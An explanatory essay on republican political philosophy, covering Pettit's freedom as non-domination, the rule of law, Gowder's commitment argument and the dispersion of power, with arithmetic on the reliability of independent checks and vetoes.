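# What keeps powerful institutions from dominating: non-manipulability, dispersion of power and insulation

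## Freedom as non-domination and why it makes demands on institutions

Republicanism, meaning the tradition in political philosophy and not any modern party, holds that people are free when no one has uncontrolled power over them. The tradition began in ancient Rome, where writers contrasted the free citizen with the slave who lived at the will of a *dominus*, or master. Thinkers in the Italian city republics took it up, as did English critics of royal power in the seventeenth century and American colonists in the eighteenth. In the nineteenth century it lost ground to a liberal view that freedom means being left alone. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived it in the late twentieth century. Pettit, author of *Republicanism* (1997), has done the most to work out what it would require of a government.

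### The kindly master

A slave with a gentle master may pass most days as he likes. The law lets the master whip or confine him at will, but the master never does. If freedom is the absence of interference, as the liberal view holds, this slave has a good deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds the case of a slave who studies his master's moods and learns to keep on his good side, and so suffers less interference every year. On the liberal view he grows steadily freer, although the master's rights over him have not changed.

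Republicans conclude that counting interferences is the wrong way to measure freedom. *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple* (Pettit, 2002) cites the seventeenth-century English writer Algernon Sidney, who held that a man who serves "the best and gentlest man in the world" is as much a slave as one who serves the worst. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

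Republicans build on a good argument for the liberal view. Isaiah Berlin, the best-known modern defender of that view, was attacking an even thinner idea of freedom, which Pettit traces to Thomas Hobbes, on which an obstacle makes you unfree only if it blocks what you actually want to do. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to enjoy prison. He held that a choice is free only if every door is open, including the doors you don't want to try. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the doors at will, so that you walk through only because the doorkeeper lets you. A slave who charms his master into letting him do as he likes is therefore still unfree, as is the prisoner who learns to like his cell.

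A precise account of freedom as non-domination needs two definitions, and *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) starts both from a single choice among options. Another agent interferes with the choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. A penalty counts as replacement, since a fine on an option leaves the chooser with a different and worse one. Deception also counts as interference, as does fixing an agenda so that an option never comes up. An offer that the chooser may refuse does not count, because it only adds an option. Illness and bad luck do not count either, because no one wills them, but they can take away a person's capacity to choose or leave them at the mercy of someone who has what they need.

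Domination is the power to interfere in someone's choice at will or nearly at will. Such power is traditionally called "arbitrary", a word Pettit uses descriptively to mean unchecked. An observer can therefore establish whether a power is arbitrary before deciding whether any particular use of it would be wrong. Arbitrary power need not be unpredictable, since a slave who can predict what his master will do is still dominated, and calling it arbitrary does not imply that it is unjust. Domination comes in degrees, depending on how serious the possible interference is and how much risk the person who could interfere would run by doing so.

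One of Pettit's examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates how someone can interfere without dominating. Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however hard she pleads. One evening she pleads and he refuses. Bob interferes, because Andrea can no longer have a drink that night, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is acting on her instructions and she can have the key back with a day's notice.

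In another version of the story, Bob has taken the key without asking and Andrea cannot get it back, but he is obliging and unlocks the cupboard whenever she wants a drink. Each drink still depends on his willingness, and she could do nothing if he tired of the arrangement. Bob dominates Andrea without interfering with her, as a kindly master does.

Republicanism is politically interesting largely because it treats a fair law like Bob in the original story. Jeremy Bentham held that every law takes away some liberty, so a law can serve freedom only by preventing more interference than it inflicts. John Locke had thought that a law which "serves to hedge us in only from Bogs and Precipices" hardly deserved to be called confinement. Pettit agrees with Locke, but holds that even a law its makers cannot shape at will "conditions" freedom, in the terms of the 2002 article. Such a law narrows the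 choices people can make without a master, much as poverty or a handicap does, whereas domination "compromises" freedom itself.

Pettit therefore ranks domination without interference as worse than interference without domination, whereas Skinner, as Pettit reads him, counts them as equally bad. Skinner's position has some merit. A community could regulate its members' lives in every detail under well-known rules that no one could bend, and few people would want to live there. So even if non-domination comes first in judging a law, it cannot be the only thing that matters.

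### From tracking interests to control

If the trouble with a master is that his power is unchecked, an account of domination has to say what counts as a check. Pettit's 1997 answer was based on interests. As he worded the test in 2002, power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to track the "avowed or readily avowable interests" of those affected. For a state, the relevant interests are those its citizens share. An observer applying this test has to find out what interests people profess, or would readily profess if asked, and whether anything compels the powerful party to act on them. A ruler who serves everyone's interests out of kindness fails the test, because nothing compels him to do so.

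The liberal philosopher Ian Carter objected, as Dzoba explains in *Guarding Against Imperium*, that this test builds moral judgements into the definition of freedom. Suppose the state wants to take a man's house, against his interest, to build a road that serves the common interest. Whether this makes him unfree depends on how much weight the common interest deserves and on what one thinks a state is for. The objection is that we should be able to tell whether he is free without settling such questions.

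In work from 2008 and 2012, Pettit answered the objection by turning from interests to control. On this view, another agent does not dominate you if you can check or cancel its power to interfere with you, whether or not your wishes are wise. The 2012 book *On the People's Terms*, as quoted by Dzoba, defines control as having influence over a process and using that influence to give the result a direction. A passenger who grabs at the wheel, for example, influences where a car goes but does not control it.

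The control test therefore requires different evidence. An observer looks at how decisions are made: who can exert pressure, whether that pressure moves results in a direction those people seek, and, where the power belongs to a state, whether each citizen has an equal share in it. No one has to judge what is good for them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the later word, "uncontrolled", as a clearer name for what Pettit had always meant by "arbitrary". That seems right about the word, but the 1997 and 2012 tests can give different verdicts. They agree in ordinary cases, because the people most likely to force a government to track the citizens' interests are the citizens. They disagree when a strict outside supervisor compels a trustee to serve the professed interests of beneficiaries who can neither instruct nor remove the trustee or the supervisor. The trustee passes the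 1997 test, because the supervisor forces the trustee to track those interests. By the 2012 test the beneficiaries are unfree, because they control neither the trustee nor the supervisor and have no recourse if the supervisor stops enforcing the duty.

Republicans disagree about such cases. Frank Lovett, another leading figure in the revival, counts power as non-arbitrary when effective and publicly known rules, procedures or goals reliably control it. On his account, the beneficiaries might have no complaint if the supervision was dependable enough and everyone knew its terms. On most versions of Pettit's later view, they would still have a complaint. The choice between the accounts matters for any institution that serves people well under rules they had no part in making.

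### Why good will and a good record are not enough

Suppose an employer has the legal power to fire staff for their political opinions but has not used it in twenty years. At election time, an employee states her views in public. In the vocabulary of Pettit, who uses a similar case, she has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks by permission. If a change in what the employer wants, brought on by a new owner or an embarrassing headline, would be enough to get her fired under the same law and contract, the employer dominates her now, even while it leaves her alone. An enforceable ban on such dismissals would change her position, but a kinder employer would not.

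A reasonable objection is that a very low probability of interference should be enough for freedom. William Paley raised it in 1785, and Carter and other present-day liberals have renewed it, suggesting that "non-domination" may be a roundabout term for secure non-interference. Goldwater goes further, arguing that even the lucky slave suffers actual interference, so the liberal view can explain the case without the idea of non-domination.

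Pettit replies to the point about probability by distinguishing two senses of "possible". It is possible *that* some stranger will one day gain power over you, and this risk should worry you in proportion to its likelihood. But when it is possible *for* your employer to ruin you at will, the employer already has power over you. You then have reason to worry about both the chance of harm and the subjection itself. The employer's good will makes harm less likely but does not reduce the subjection.

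The republican remedy for domination is to reduce the ruler's power over subjects. A long line of books known as "mirrors for princes" tried instead to improve rulers' character. Someone who cared only about the probability of ill treatment would have to count that as another way of making subjects free.

A sceptic can grant all of this and still see no harm in a power that will certainly never be used. Republicans can reply that such certainty is rare, and that anyone who knows another person could ruin them has reason to flatter that person and keep quiet, even when the odds of ruin are small. This reply does not cover people who are unaware of the power. In their case, republicans have to rely entirely on the claim that subjection is bad in itself. Pettit accepts that people who learn only afterwards that someone had such power over them were, on his view, less free at the time.

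The theory also does not demand protection against everything. Almost anyone in the street could hit a passer-by. Criminal law does not remove that ability, but it punishes assault so that nobody can strike at will and with impunity. The protection has to cover what Pettit calls the basic liberties, including speech, association, movement and the choice of work, each defined so that everyone can exercise it at the same time. Social norms can provide part of this protection. Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test to determine how much is enough: people should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from the other's power to interfere. The test is rough, and what counts as a good reason depends on local standards, so it will not settle close cases.

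### Dominium and imperium

Republicans use the Latin words *dominium* for domination by private parties and *imperium* for domination by the state.

Law is the main remedy for dominium. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law and customs of the day give Torvald power over his wife Nora, and Pettit argues that no amount of good will on Torvald's side would free her. A different marriage law might free her. The same reasoning applies to employers, prison wardens and large companies, so it gives the state many tasks. Among these, Pettit includes criminal, tort and contract law, special protections for workers and consumers, and the right to divorce or to join a union. He also includes schooling, medical care, a basic level of income and access to a lawyer, because a hungry or homeless person may have to take whatever terms a richer one offers.

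A state that can protect its citizens against domination will have police, courts, prisons and the power to tax, and will be far stronger than any husband or employer. Pettit concedes that such a state is likely to be strong enough to dominate its citizens itself. In his earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Republicanism* (2003), he called the state "a two-edged sword": an absolute monarch dominates every subject, and a faction that controls the state dominates everyone outside the faction.

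Mild government does not solve this problem, for the same reason that a mild master does not free a slave. A colony that rebels against an empire's benign neglect need not lose freedom, even if its own government passes many more laws than the empire did. Counting acts of interference would wrongly show a loss because it leaves out the empire's power to interfere. Joseph Priestley argued in 1769 that, although the American colonies were lightly governed, the power by which the English could compel the colonists to pay one penny was enough to compel them to pay their last.

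Abolishing the state would not end domination, because the strong would then dominate the weak unhindered. Pettit (2012) argues in *On the People's Terms* that state coercion need not dominate anyone so long as citizens share equally in control over those in power. This requires institutions that can give citizens such control even over officials who would prefer to escape it, because a check that works only with an official's consent leaves that official in charge.

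In *Republicanism*, Pettit names three conditions that public institutions should satisfy to resist manipulation: the empire-of-law condition, the dispersion-of-power condition and the counter-majoritarian condition. He also requires contestation.

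## Non-manipulability and the rule of law

Pettit's three conditions all derive from one requirement he calls non-manipulability. In chapter 6 of *Republicanism* and in the book's closing list of propositions, Pettit (1997) holds that institutions meant for public ends should resist, as far as possible, being used at anyone's private will. Neither a minister nor a majority party should be able to turn the tax office on a rival.

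In *The rule of law*, Gowder (2016) illustrates a closely related idea with a 1916 story by the Indian writer Munshi Premchand. Two friends, Jumman and Alagu, fall out when Alagu, as head of the village council, rules against Jumman in a dispute with his aunt. Alagu later brings a claim over an unpaid debt, when Jumman is head of the council. Everyone expects revenge, but Jumman finds for Alagu because he feels that, as head, he is no one's friend or enemy. Gowder calls this role separation, meaning that the power belongs to the office and its holder may use it only for the office's purposes. In a law journal article, Gowder describes the opposite, in which a state's powers become "a personal possession" of some individual or group.

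Alagu got justice only because his enemy, Jumman, had a change of heart. Pettit wants institutions under which Alagu would not have needed to wonder about Jumman's motives.

Non-manipulability concerns who can control an institution, not whether its purposes are good. A disaster relief fund has an excellent purpose, but if a minister can hand out the money as he pleases, he can use it to buy silence. A law might impose a flat fine on anyone caught begging, and officials might apply it equally to every beggar. No one could use that law for private ends, but it may still be cruel and useless. Gowder discusses a harder case, a law that allows judges to issue torture warrants. Officials who follow it exactly still terrorise people. For this reason, Pettit discusses the aims of a republican state in one chapter and its forms in the next, and a government has to meet the standards for both.

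Each of Pettit's three conditions guards against a way that a person or faction could take control of a system of government. The empire-of-law condition, which concerns the content and place of laws, requires government to act by law, because those in power could otherwise decide each case as they like. The dispersion-of-power condition, which concerns the daily operation of laws, requires legal powers to be divided among several hands, because people who write the laws, carry them out and judge disputes about them can interpret them to suit themselves. The counter-majoritarian condition, which concerns how laws change, requires some laws to be harder to change, because otherwise whoever controls a bare majority could quickly rewrite any law.

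This is a practical argument, not a proof. Each condition makes manipulation harder but not impossible, and other devices, such as choosing jurors by lot, serve the same purpose. The conditions can also conflict, since a body strong enough to block a bad majority is an attractive target for any faction that can capture it. An essay by a critic of Pettit on the University of Oxford's politics blog calls the first two conditions "relatively uncontroversial" and objects only to the last.

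### The empire-of-law condition

The phrase goes back to James Harrington, a seventeenth-century English republican who wanted an empire of laws and not of men. Pettit's condition requires that laws take a certain form and that government act through such laws even where it could decide case by case.

A law should be general, applying to everyone who fits a description, including lawmakers. The opposite is a bill of attainder, in which a legislature declares a named person guilty without a trial. Lawmakers who must obey their own speed limits and pay their own taxes have some reason to keep them bearable, but a legislator who will never be poor can vote for a harsh vagrancy law at no personal risk. Stanford's *The Rule of Law* says that government must act within the law in everything it does and be legally accountable when someone suspects that it has not.

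Laws must also be public and intelligible. Gowder imagines a King Rex who writes his laws in a private language, Rexish. The words may have an exact meaning, and the nobles may be strong enough to force Rex to obey. But they can't tell when he has broken a law, so he does as he likes. If all the officials but nobody else can understand Rexish, the officials can hold one another to the law, but everyone else has to hope that they will.

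A prospective law applies only to what people do after it is passed. A ruler who can pass retroactive laws can wait until an enemy has acted and then make the act a crime. Laws also need some stability, because people cannot learn a law that changes every month, and a lawmaker who keeps changing it can fit it to each new case. Vague laws give officials a similar opportunity. If disturbing good order is a crime and no one knows in advance what that covers, a police officer can arrest almost anyone and decide afterwards what the offence was.

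Laws like these give officials what Gowder calls open threats, meaning a capacity to harm someone that an official can use largely at whim. This is very close to arbitrary power in Pettit's sense. Someone stopped by a KGB officer had reason to cringe even if internal rules bound the officer, because people cannot appeal to rules they do not know.

The other part of the condition applies where law is only one way of getting something done. A city could support its theatres by a formula based on seats sold, or the mayor could choose which theatres to support. Pettit prefers the formula. Someone who decides case by case already knows who will gain and who will lose, whereas a rule has to be written before most of the cases arise, and its writer must then treat friends and enemies alike or be seen to break it. The formula also gives the theatres a standard they can hold the city to.

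Acting by rule has drawbacks. A funding formula will underfund some good theatre that a sensible mayor would have saved. The formal analysis in *Republican freedom and the rule of law* (2006) points to a further difficulty, because it treats a rule-of-law requirement as part of republican freedom itself, whereas liberals can support the rule of law only as a separate good. Freedom then has two dimensions, scope (how many choices people have) and robustness (how securely they have them), and more of one can mean less of the other. The article concludes that republicans find this trade-off harder to solve than liberals do. A generous official may well allow people more choices than any rule would, and a republican has to explain why they should prefer the smaller set that they can count on.

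### A permit office

Suppose a city requires a permit to sell food from a street stall, and the head of the permit office may grant or refuse one as she sees fit. She can turn down a man who campaigned against the mayor, or delay an application until she gets a bribe. A rejected applicant cannot show that she decided wrongly, because no standard governs her decision. Even if she is honest, stallholders will find it wise to flatter her.

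The council then publishes a rule. Any adult who holds a food hygiene certificate, pays a fifty-dollar fee and names a vacant pitch at least ten metres from a road junction gets a one-year permit. The office must take applications in the order they arrive and explain every refusal in writing. The rule covers only applications made after its publication, and it applies to councillors' relatives too.

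The head has now lost much of her power. She has little to sell, because a qualified applicant is entitled to the permit without paying her and can challenge a refusal in court. The man who campaigned against the mayor can campaign again without putting his permit at risk. She cannot invent a new requirement once she has seen who is applying. The rule also makes abuse easier to detect, because a refusal that would once have looked like a judgement call is now a breach that a judge or reporter can recognise without knowing anything about street food.

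A biased rule could still meet all these requirements. Restaurant owners who dislike the competition might persuade the council to require ten years' residence. The new rule would be public, prospective and the same for everyone, but it would keep recent immigrants out of the trade. *Equal Law in an Unequal World* (Gowder 2014) uses William Blake's version of this complaint as an epigraph: "One Law for the Lion & Ox is Oppression". The restaurant owners would have manipulated the institution while the council was writing the rule, and no one could tell this from the rule's form.

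Gowder's own definition of generality would exclude them. In *The rule of law*, he counts a law as general only if lawmakers could give everyone concerned public reasons that justify every distinction it draws. The hygiene certificate passes, and the ten years' residence very probably fails. But people who apply this test have to decide what counts as a justification, and honest people will disagree. Ian Carter objected that Pettit's interest test made freedom depend on this kind of moral judgement. A condition that deals only with the form of laws is easier to check but allows more injustice. In Pettit's scheme, contestation is the main safeguard against a rule like the residence requirement.

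Selective enforcement would also survive. If the city has three inspectors for six hundred stalls, and the rules on waste and awnings are so fussy that nearly every stall breaks one, an inspector can close whichever stall he likes and cite a real violation. Inspectors then have the discretion that permit officials used to have. Choosing stalls for inspection by lot would remove much of it, and so would a public record of visits, which would let stallholders see whether the mayor's critics get more than their share.

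The hardest abuse to detect is lying about the facts to which a rule is applied. One person measures and records whether a pitch is ten metres from the junction, and a clerk stamps the date that determines who applied first. If either of them lies, the office can apply the rule correctly and still reach the result that someone paid for. Anyone who reviews the file will find the decision correct, as they would if a computer had applied the rule to the same false entries. The applicant needs a second source of facts, such as a stamped receipt or the right to have someone else measure the distance, because even a clearly drafted rule can be applied to false facts.

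### Discretion that no rule removes

Even the permit rule, which looks mechanical, takes judgment to apply. If a street holds a market on Saturdays, it is unclear whether a pitch there is free. It may also be unclear whether roasted chestnuts are the kind of food that requires a certificate. Gowder accepts that no text can settle every situation in advance, so every rule leaves officials some choice. If any discretion at all made power arbitrary, no government could satisfy the empire-of-law condition.

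Gowder judges a vague legal power by how much harm it can do and how easily one official can use it, though he gives no formula for how much vagueness is too much. In the United States, the government can take land for a "public purpose" if it pays "just compensation." Both phrases are vague, but he regards the power as arguably acceptable because the process is slow, it usually involves elected or administrative bodies, and independent judges review it. A law that let the police arrest people "whenever it is just" would be no vaguer but far more dangerous, because one officer can make an arrest in a minute and the harm is immediate.

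He asks officials to make the remaining choices in good faith, by which he means that they must act as if the rules gave them reasons, whatever their private motives. A police officer who thinks drunk driving is worse than speeding may spend more time on drunk drivers, because the law treats both as dangerous and leaves the priorities open, but may not start arresting people for driving in the rain.

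Gowder admits that good faith is an ambiguous standard, and he relies on explanation to make it more precise. If a law bans driving at an "unreasonable" speed and a judge convicts without giving reasons, "unreasonable" means whatever she had in mind, and the law might as well be in a private language of judges. If she has to hear the driver's argument, answer it and publish her answer, other people can learn what the word means and object if she later uses it differently. The head of the permit office could similarly publish her decision on the chestnut seller, and would then have to treat the next seller the same way or explain the difference.

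Requiring officials to explain their decisions is less effective against clever ones, who can find a respectable reason for most decisions. In a close case, there are respectable reasons on both sides. Explanations also need an audience that understands them and can act on a bad one. Gowder holds that where written rules leave officials more room, something else has to constrain them more tightly, whether social norms, political competition or checks by other officials. A republican can accept this, because republicans object to unchecked power, and discretion under effective checks is not unchecked. But it follows that the empire-of-law condition cannot prevent domination on its own.

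### Who makes the powerful obey

A written rule does not restrain anyone by itself. If a permit office ignores the rule, a court can order it to comply. If the office ignores the court, the police may step in. But if the government controls the police, the applicant seems to have no one left to turn to. Adding another official to enforce the rule doesn't solve the problem, because someone would have to make that official do it.

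Gowder (2016), in *The logic of commitment*, argues that law needs support from outside the legal system to bind the powerful. It binds them only while enough people with enough political, economic or military power of their own are committed to upholding it. If a king can order his judges about in practice, they are independent in name only. Gowder regards it as a tautology that the rule of law exists where there are independent judges, because judges whose rulings take effect already have the backing of a community that insists on obedience to the law.

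On this account, courts add information. Suppose a government does something that many citizens think is illegal. Each of them may be ready to protest or vote it out, but only if others will do the same, and none can be sure that the others agree. When a trusted court declares the act illegal, everyone learns of the ruling at once and knows that everyone else has too. Politicians can foresee the reaction and usually back down before it starts, which is why courts can appear to enforce their own judgments.

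Several kinds of institution could send such a signal. Athens used mass juries of ordinary citizens. British judges can declare that legislation violates rights, and Parliament has sometimes changed the law in response, though it doesn't have to. In principle, a newspaper editor could also send the signal, if people trusted the editor enough to punish any government the paper condemned. Gowder also cites a worldwide study by Law and Versteeg, who found that a country's level of democracy was a better predictor of whether its government respected constitutional rights than whether its constitution provided for judicial review. That fits his argument, but democracies differ from other countries in many ways, and he warns that his evidence doesn't fully support the chapter's claims.

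He also puts the bargain into equations. Picture an elite of 100 people and 1,000 ordinary citizens, with 10,000 units of benefits that the law distributes among them. If the elite break the law and take everything without bribing anyone, each of them can expect

(1 − πμ) × 100 units,

where μ is the share of power that ordinary citizens hold and π is the proportion of citizens that the elite expect to resist. The product πμ is the chance that the elite will fail and end up with nothing. Under a perfectly equal law each person has about 9 units, so the elite will leave the law alone only if they put that chance above roughly 91 per cent. If the law already gives them half of all the benefits, or 50 units each, a chance just above 50 per cent will hold them back. The thresholds are so high partly because failure costs this elite only their benefits, with no prison to follow.

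The deterrent is the product of citizens' power and their expectation that others will act, so citizens who hold most of the power but do not expect one another to act are nearly as helpless as citizens with none. Equal law also leaves the elite with more to gain by seizing everything. Citizens weigh any bribe against what the law gives them and the penalty for a failed revolt, so the elite can cheaply buy off those who get little from the law.

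The argument implies that law protects the people whose support it depends on, which is an uncomfortable conclusion for republicans. Athenian law treated poor male citizens as the equals of rich ones because poor men had the numbers and arms to hold magistrates to it. Women, slaves and resident foreigners could not enforce the law and were not treated as equals under it. Gowder describes the United States as having the rule of law for whites only before the abolition of slavery and, to a lesser degree, under the later segregation laws. In his view, legal order helps people coordinate to defend power they already hold, but it cannot give power to those who have none. Pettit's requirement of an equal share in control is much more demanding, and a state can follow its laws faithfully for centuries without coming close to meeting it.

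Gowder also considers a ruler who publishes laws, makes every junior official follow them and obeys them herself, because orderly government brings in more tax. Her subjects may never see a law broken. But like the kindly master, she still dominates all of them, because nobody could make her obey the laws. Her junior officials do not dominate anyone, because she keeps them in check.

Gowder expects that, over long periods, law that serves more people will tend to last longer, because a larger group of defenders can survive more kinds of shock. He allows for exceptions, since small groups organise more easily than large ones, and an elite that gains enormously from an unequal system may defend it harder than a whole people will defend one that is mildly good for everybody. People also act from motives other than self-interest. He thinks some of those who rioted in Los Angeles in 1992, after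 a jury acquitted the police officers who had beaten Rodney King, had stopped respecting a legal system that treated them with contempt, whether or not they stood to gain by its collapse.

Commitment can also fail when nobody's opinion of the law has changed. Gowder describes a kingdom whose nobles keep the monarch within the law because she depends on them for soldiers. The merchants have no part in this arrangement, and the law ignores their interests. Then the monarch develops a central administration that can raise and run an army. The nobles still want the law, but they can no longer enforce it alone. If the merchants join them and the two groups are strong enough together, the law may come to protect both. Otherwise the monarch can disregard the law whenever she chooses.

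## Dispersing power among separate bodies

The monarch in Gowder's kingdom could ignore the law once she had her own army, because only the nobles had ever been able to make her obey it. Any government restrained by a single check has the same weakness. Pettit's dispersion-of-power condition guards against this by dividing legal powers among bodies that can stop one another.

Suppose a mayor wants to drive a critic out of the street-food trade. If the mayor's office writes the permit rules, issues the permits and hears the appeals, he can do it with one order. If the council writes the rules, a permit office applies them and a court hears appeals, he has to get his way in several places. Different people work in each, so a threat that frightens a clerk does nothing to the judge. They also have different incentives, since the head of the permit office may be hoping for promotion, while a judge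 with a secure post gains nothing by pleasing the mayor. And they have different sources of information. The court can hear the critic's side and order a new measurement of the pitch, so a false entry in the permit office's file need not decide the appeal.

The protection comes more from differences between the bodies than from how many there are. If the councillors, the permit staff and the judges all owe their jobs to the mayor, the division of power between them is only formal.

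### Four kinds of division

A constitution can give lawmaking, administration and judging to different bodies. A legislature that cannot try anyone does not control who is convicted under its laws, which makes it harder to aim a law at an enemy.

Several bodies can also share one function, so that each has a veto, as when two houses of a legislature share lawmaking. Pettit, in *A republican dispersion of powers*, suggests that even the rule of precedent might count as this kind of sharing, since it makes today's judges share their power with earlier ones.

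Separating powers can conflict with sharing them. A president who can veto a bill takes part in lawmaking, which a strict separation would forbid. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, complains in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice?* that people often confuse the reasons for separating functions, for checks and balances, and for dispersing power in general. A constitution probably needs more than one of the three. The history *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers* finds that separation on its own has "uniformly failed" to support a stable and effective system, and that constitutional theories have had to combine it with balance and mutual checks. This is unsurprising, because bodies with no role in one another's work have no means of stopping one another.

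A federation divides power by territory. A party that loses a national election can still govern a region, where it keeps officials, a budget and a platform from which to oppose the national government. But a strong regional government may shield its residents from the national government while dominating some of them itself.

Finally, a government can hand tasks to independent agencies, which Pettit calls outsourcing. His examples include statistics bureaus, electoral commissions, central banks and inspectorates. A minister who doesn't control the unemployment figures can't hide a failure by changing them. But the legislature or the executive usually appoints an agency's head, so its independence depends on how easily the government can ignore or overrule its findings.

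### From Rome to Philadelphia

Polybius, a Greek who came to Rome as a hostage in the second century BCE, made the idea of dispersing power famous as the "mixed constitution". Pettit's draft paper *Dispersing Power within the State* (2024) describes the Roman system that Polybius admired. Magistrates had to be fairly wealthy men and win a vote of the citizens. Only they could propose laws, which only a popular assembly could pass. The Senate, made up of present and former magistrates, gave influential advice but neither passed laws nor chose the magistrates. Two consuls shared the highest office. A citizen with a grievance against an official could appeal to one of ten tribunes, and juries of up to a hundred citizens heard criminal cases.

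Polybius compared the consuls to a monarchy, the Senate to an aristocracy and the assemblies to a democracy, and held that each could thwart the ambitions of the others. The Romans had arrived at this system through one adjustment after another in response to complaints, rather than by design. This system still left the wealthy with a great deal of power, and women and slaves had no vote.

The Italian city republics of the Middle Ages had a saying that where there are many councils, the people are safe. Machiavelli defended the mixed constitution in his *Discourses*, which appeared in 1531 and influenced the English revolutionaries of the next century. In the 1730s Montesquieu found the same virtue in the British constitution, which he thought both shared and separated power. The two houses of Parliament and the executive had to agree before a bill became law, but he wanted judges to act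 independently of them all. He described political liberty as the peace of mind that comes from believing oneself secure, which is close to the standard in Pettit's eyeball test.

James Madison and the other framers of the United States Constitution drew on these models. Madison wanted a national government that was stronger than the existing one but had to control itself, and he expected the checks mainly to restrain tyrannical majorities. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Dispersion of Power* (2017), the political theorist Samuel Bagg writes that Madison came to see that devices meant to restrain majorities more often protected the privileges of a few, and by 1833 was defending majority government against its critics. The political scientist Robert Dahl later made the same complaint about the American system's checks, and Bagg thinks Dahl was largely right.

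### Can a divided state be sovereign and democratic?

Jean Bodin argued in 1576 that a mixed constitution was impossible. He was writing four years after the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of French Protestants, when France seemed close to collapse and some authors were defending a right to resist kings. He reasoned that laws are commands and so need a commander, and that there can be only one, or the laws might contradict each other. In his view, the commander's own laws cannot bind him, because he is their source, and no one else within the state can have power over him. Bodin preferred a king as sovereign but accepted that an assembly voting by majority could fill the role. Thomas Hobbes also thought a mixed constitution was impossible, and compared it to a man with another man growing out of his side.

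Pettit agrees with Bodin that a working state needs a single bearer of final authority, but denies that this has to be one of the state's parts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford tours all the colleges and then asks to see the university. The colleges make up the university by following common rules for admitting students and granting degrees. In the same way, voters, legislators, courts and agencies make up a state by following common rules for producing law, and the state as a whole is the sovereign.

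A divided state is therefore not a contradiction, but it works only while its parts follow the common rules. If a president and a supreme court each claim the last word on a question and accept no procedure for settling the dispute, the state has two final authorities on that question, as Bodin feared. So a divided constitution needs clear rules about which body prevails on which questions, and enough people committed to enforcing them.

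The democratic objection to dispersing power is that it frustrates the will of the people. This objection owes a lot to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who held that an assembly of citizens could express a "general will" if its members were well informed, avoided factions and voted for the common good. Later politicians used the idea without these conditions, so that whoever wins an election can claim to speak for the people. Populist leaders go further and deny that courts, agencies or protesters have any right to obstruct the winner, usually on the grounds that nobody elected them.

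Pettit calls the will of the people a myth. Different voting rules or district boundaries can turn the same opinions into different results. Majorities can also contradict themselves, even when every voter is consistent. Suppose a council of three is deciding whether to build a bridge. Ann thinks the city needs the bridge and can afford it. Ben thinks the city needs it but can't afford it, and Cora thinks the city can afford it but doesn't need it. The council would vote two to one that the bridge is needed, two to one that it is affordable, and two to one that it is not both needed and affordable.

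He then returns to an older Greek sense of democracy, in which ordinary people have a great deal of power by whatever means. Elections are one means, and a dispersed system offers others, such as challenging officials in court or in the streets. This second reply matters more than the first, because showing that no leader embodies the people's will does not show that a judge or a central banker understands it any better. The other means must give ordinary citizens real influence, and poor citizens must be able to use them about as easily as rich ones.

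### What another check adds and what it costs

Hobbes also worried, more practically, that "powers divided mutually destroy each other". Simple arithmetic with invented figures shows why dispersing power is attractive and why his worry is still serious.

Suppose three bodies review what an official does, and each misses an abuse 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, meaning that one body's failure makes another's no more likely, the chance that all three miss it is

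0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1 per cent. Three mediocre checks make one very good one.

Now suppose that some shared cause disables all three bodies 5 per cent of the time. One party may have appointed all their members, or all three may rely on the same false report. The rest of the time they fail independently, as before. The chance that all three fail is now

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.051,

or about 5.1 per cent, roughly fifty times higher. A fourth body with the same weakness would only reduce this to about 5.01 per cent, and a hundred more could not bring it below 5. Freeing just one of the original three from the shared cause would do far more. All three would then fail together only about 0.6 per cent of the time. A reformer with a limited budget should therefore give one inspector separate funding and separate sources before hiring a second inspector who reads the same files. The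 same would hold for several AI systems that check one another after training on the same data.

Every body with a veto can also block good measures. If six bodies each approve a good measure 90 per cent of the time, and they decide independently, the measure passes all six only 53 per cent of the time. The table below also assumes that each body wrongly approves a bad measure 10 per cent of the time.

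| Bodies that must approve | Bad measure passes | Good measure passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 73% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 53% |

Adding a second body removes nine-tenths of the risk but blocks nine more good measures in a hundred. Going from three bodies to six removes a risk that was already tiny and blocks another twenty good measures in a hundred. Real bodies, however, are never fully independent. When the same party controls all six, both good and bad measures pass more often than the table shows.

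A faction that only wants to block a change also benefits from the extra vetoes. If an industry has a one-in-ten chance of winning over each of six bodies, it has a 47 per cent chance of winning over at least one, which is enough to block the change. So although dispersion makes it hard to seize the state for a new purpose, it also helps factions easily defend unfair advantages the law already gives them.

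### Australia and the United States

Critics who raise the efficiency objection today usually point to the United States, and Pettit accepts much of their description: polarised voters, powerful lobbies, gridlock, politicised courts and a constitution that is almost impossible to amend. He thinks the country could ease some of these troubles without changing its basic structure, by limiting campaign spending, making voting compulsory, making the constitution easier to amend and appointing judges differently. He suspects that polarisation, lobbying and gridlock come from dispersing power too radically, which would make them harder to fix.

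His alternative is the moderate dispersion he finds in Australia. Like the United States, Australia is a federation with a written constitution, two elected houses and courts that can review legislation. It also has independent bodies, including an electoral commission, an audit office and an anti-corruption commission. But Americans elect their president separately from the legislature, whereas Australian legislators choose the prime minister and can bring the government down. Members of the governing party therefore have to vote together to stay in power.

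In the 2020 article, Pettit describes the difference in terms of authors and editors. In Australia the governing party is in effect the only author of laws, while the opposition, courts, agencies and citizens act as editors who can object and demand changes. In the United States almost any group of legislators can be an author, and almost any other group can edit the bill beyond recognition before it leaves Congress.

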